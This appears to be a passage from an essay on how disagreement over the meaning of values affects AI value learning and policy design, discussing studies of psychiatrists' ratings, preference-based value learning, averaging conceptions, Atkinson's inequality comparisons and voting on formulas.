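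Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that language models gave to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists had similar training and followed the same instructions. The researchers measured the psychiatrists' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight aspects they rated, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum.

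The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In interviews, one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged in the conversation, and the third emphasised cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect different professional philosophies rather than carelessness. Three people are too few to show how common each philosophy is.

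Agreement can also be low because some raters are stricter than others. If one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 points and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, they still agree on the order of the answers and the differences between them. This may explain some of the psychiatrists' disagreement, because their ratings differed in a consistent direction, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern among experts who rated business ideas. Their average scores differed widely, especially for market size and for whether customers need the product, so the same number could reflect different thresholds. Comparing which ideas each expert places in the top half, as the paper also does, can reduce this problem. Two experts who choose the same ideas may disagree only about the range or the neutral point, while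 experts who choose different ideas probably disagree about the indicator.

None of these studies had people score whole societies for equality. To find out how contested the Gini score is, a researcher could show people distributions like A and B, ask which is more equal, and then ask separately whether each is good or bad for equality.

### Learning the values of a whole society

Researchers who learn values from data usually assume that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses one scoring function per value for the whole society, a "socially-agreed grounding", and sorts people into groups, each with its own weights.

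The researchers tested the method on a survey of 388 rail travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller chose between two routes nine times, for a total of 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that travellers care about saving time, saving money and comfort, and defined all three values themselves. A route counts as more comfortable if it has both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of the comparisons, neither route was better in both respects, so the program could rank them either way for comfort.

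With one set of weights for everyone, the learned function matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices and gave comfort about 99% of the weight. The researchers suspect that this weight resulted from the comparisons they had left open. The network that scores comfort also receives each route's price and travel time, so it could use them in those cases to predict what people would choose. The "comfort" score may therefore reflect price and travel time as well as comfort, so the weights don't necessarily show that Swiss travellers care only about comfort.

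With three groups, the method matched 84.5% of choices.

| Main value of the group | Weight on that value | Travellers | Business trips | Shopping trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 0.92 | about 262 | 6% | 9% |
| Saving time | 0.70 | about 88 | 23% | 3% |
| Saving money | 0.89 | about 38 | 3% | 16% |
| All travellers | | 388 | 9% | 8% |

The program didn't use the trip's purpose, so it is encouraging that business travellers are more common in the group that wants to save time. The number of groups was partly a judgement call. The researchers' own measure, which combines good fit with clear differences between groups, was highest with two groups, but these matched only 81.5% of choices. A network that predicted choices without using the three values matched about 96%. The researchers infer that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully explain what travellers want.

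The paper's comparisons for each value came from the researchers' definitions, and nobody asked the travellers what they find comfortable. The perfect agreement it reports with its shared meanings therefore isn't evidence that travellers share them. The same measure could reveal a contested value if people supplied the comparisons. Suppose 60% of travellers think that having fewer changes matters more for comfort than having frequent trains, and 40% think the reverse. When the two conflict, no shared function can agree with more than 60% of the travellers.

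*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to multi-step decisions. It simulated 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights, and 28 drivers with 14 sets of weights on reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The program learned from comparisons between trajectories and queried the simulated agents further during training.

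On comparisons held back for testing, the program matched 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences and 90.8% of the drivers'. It described the five types of firefighter with four or five groups, and the 14 types of driver with four to six. For single values, it matched 96.7% of comparisons for the firefighters' professionalism, but only 74.8% for the drivers' comfort.

All the drivers had the same true function for comfort, so none of these errors came from disagreement. With real people, a designer who saw a match of 75% couldn't tell whether the value was contested or the program had failed to learn it. Showing several people the same comparisons and checking how often they agree with each other would help separate the two explanations.

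Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a value's meaning can differ between agents and list separate functions for each agent as future work. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest that at least some parts of medicine lack the near-consensus these researchers expect in the field.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) instead groups judges by the values that seem to explain their answers. It scores how much of the disagreement the groups account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), based on how much remains within them. On two datasets, about duties and rights, one way of grouping scored close to 1.

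Such results need a comparison with random groups, because splitting people into groups reduces disagreement even when the groups are arbitrary. Suppose four judges are evenly divided about a case and we pair them at random. Of the three possible pairings, one puts judges who agree together and removes all the disagreement, while the other two leave each pair as divided as the whole group was. Random pairing therefore removes a third of the disagreement on average.

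### Separate functions or a shared one

If people can have different results, each person can have a separate function. Epstein and colleagues built a system that adapts to a user who has rated a small number of posts. People's ratings had a 66% higher rank correlation with its predictions than with other people's ratings, and a 28% higher one than with the raters' consensus. Because a consensus already averages out some random errors, the improvement over it suggests that individual readings of a value are stable enough to learn. A social network could use such a system to give every user a different feed.

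A tax system can't use a separate function for each person because everyone lives under the same rates. Sorting people into groups reduces the number of functions, but the designer still has to choose between them. The choice may not matter, so the designer should first search for the best rules under each function. If the same rules do well under all of them, people can adopt those rules without agreeing on what the value means.

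If the formulas recommend different rules, the designer could average the formulas, but the average may not be much of a compromise. In the crime example, we can keep the first group's figures and both groups' miss rates fixed. We can score equal precision as 1 minus twice the gap in precision, and equal false-positive rates as 1 minus twice the gap in those rates. The designer can vary how many people the program wrongly flags in the group with a base rate of 20%.

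| Wrongly flagged | Score for equal precision | Score for equal false-positive rates | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 160 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |

The average is highest when supporters of equal precision get everything they want, but only because the gap in precision changes more than the gap in false-positive rates. If the designer gives the false-positive score three times the weight of the precision score, the three averages become 0.78, 0.78 and 0.85, and supporters of equal false-positive rates get everything they want instead. The result depends on how the designer scales the conceptions against each other, and choosing that scale is the same problem as comparing different people's utilities.

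A deeper objection is that the average of several conceptions may be one that nobody holds. Jafari and colleagues call averaged ratings "arithmetic compromises" and warn that they could make a model behave incoherently. A patient who asks why an answer counts as safe deserves a reason, and the average of three philosophies may not provide one that any of the psychiatrists would give.

A public rule needs one formula even if people disagree. For example, a tax office can't apply a different idea of fairness to each taxpayer. This is the usual defence of averaging, but it doesn't show that the formula should be an average. A better defence is that the average can select an option everybody accepts, even if nobody holds the averaged function. If two psychiatrists rate one answer 5 and 1, another 1 and 5, and a third 4 and 4, the average selects the third, which both consider good. A designer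 can check whether this has happened by looking at the separate ratings of the chosen option, which the average alone doesn't show.

A designer can also choose to rank states only where all the rival formulas agree, as with a range of weights. For inequality, a principled set of formulas contains every measure that ignores who holds which amount, stays the same when everyone's wealth doubles, and shows less inequality when a richer person gives something to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. The economist Anthony Atkinson showed in 1970 how to find the comparisons on which these measures agree. We add up each distribution's shares of wealth from the poorest person upwards. One distribution is more equal than another on every measure if its running total is never lower and is higher at some point.

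For A, the running totals are 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. For B, they are about 17%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The poorest two people have a larger combined share in B, but the poorest three have a larger one in A, so some measures rank A as more equal and others rank B as more equal. A distribution of 18, 24, 36 and 42 has totals of 15%, 35%, 65% and 100%, which makes it more equal than A on every measure in the set. Someone who rejects one of the conditions, for example because they care about absolute gaps, could still object to the ranking.

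When a decision can't wait for agreement, people can vote on the formula. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that an elected board of medical staff could decide for a hospital and that the members of a mutual-aid app could vote. They also mention negotiation, but leave open how a group should reach its decision.

Voting works well for choosing the neutral point, because the options lie on a line. Suppose five people think that the neutral Gini index is 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. If everyone prefers proposals closer to their own, the middle proposal of 0.3 beats any other in a majority vote. The average is 0.35, and the person at 0.6 could raise it to 0.43 by claiming 1.0, but the middle proposal would still be 0.3. Indicators usually have no such order, so with three or more of them, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The result may then depend on the order of the votes.
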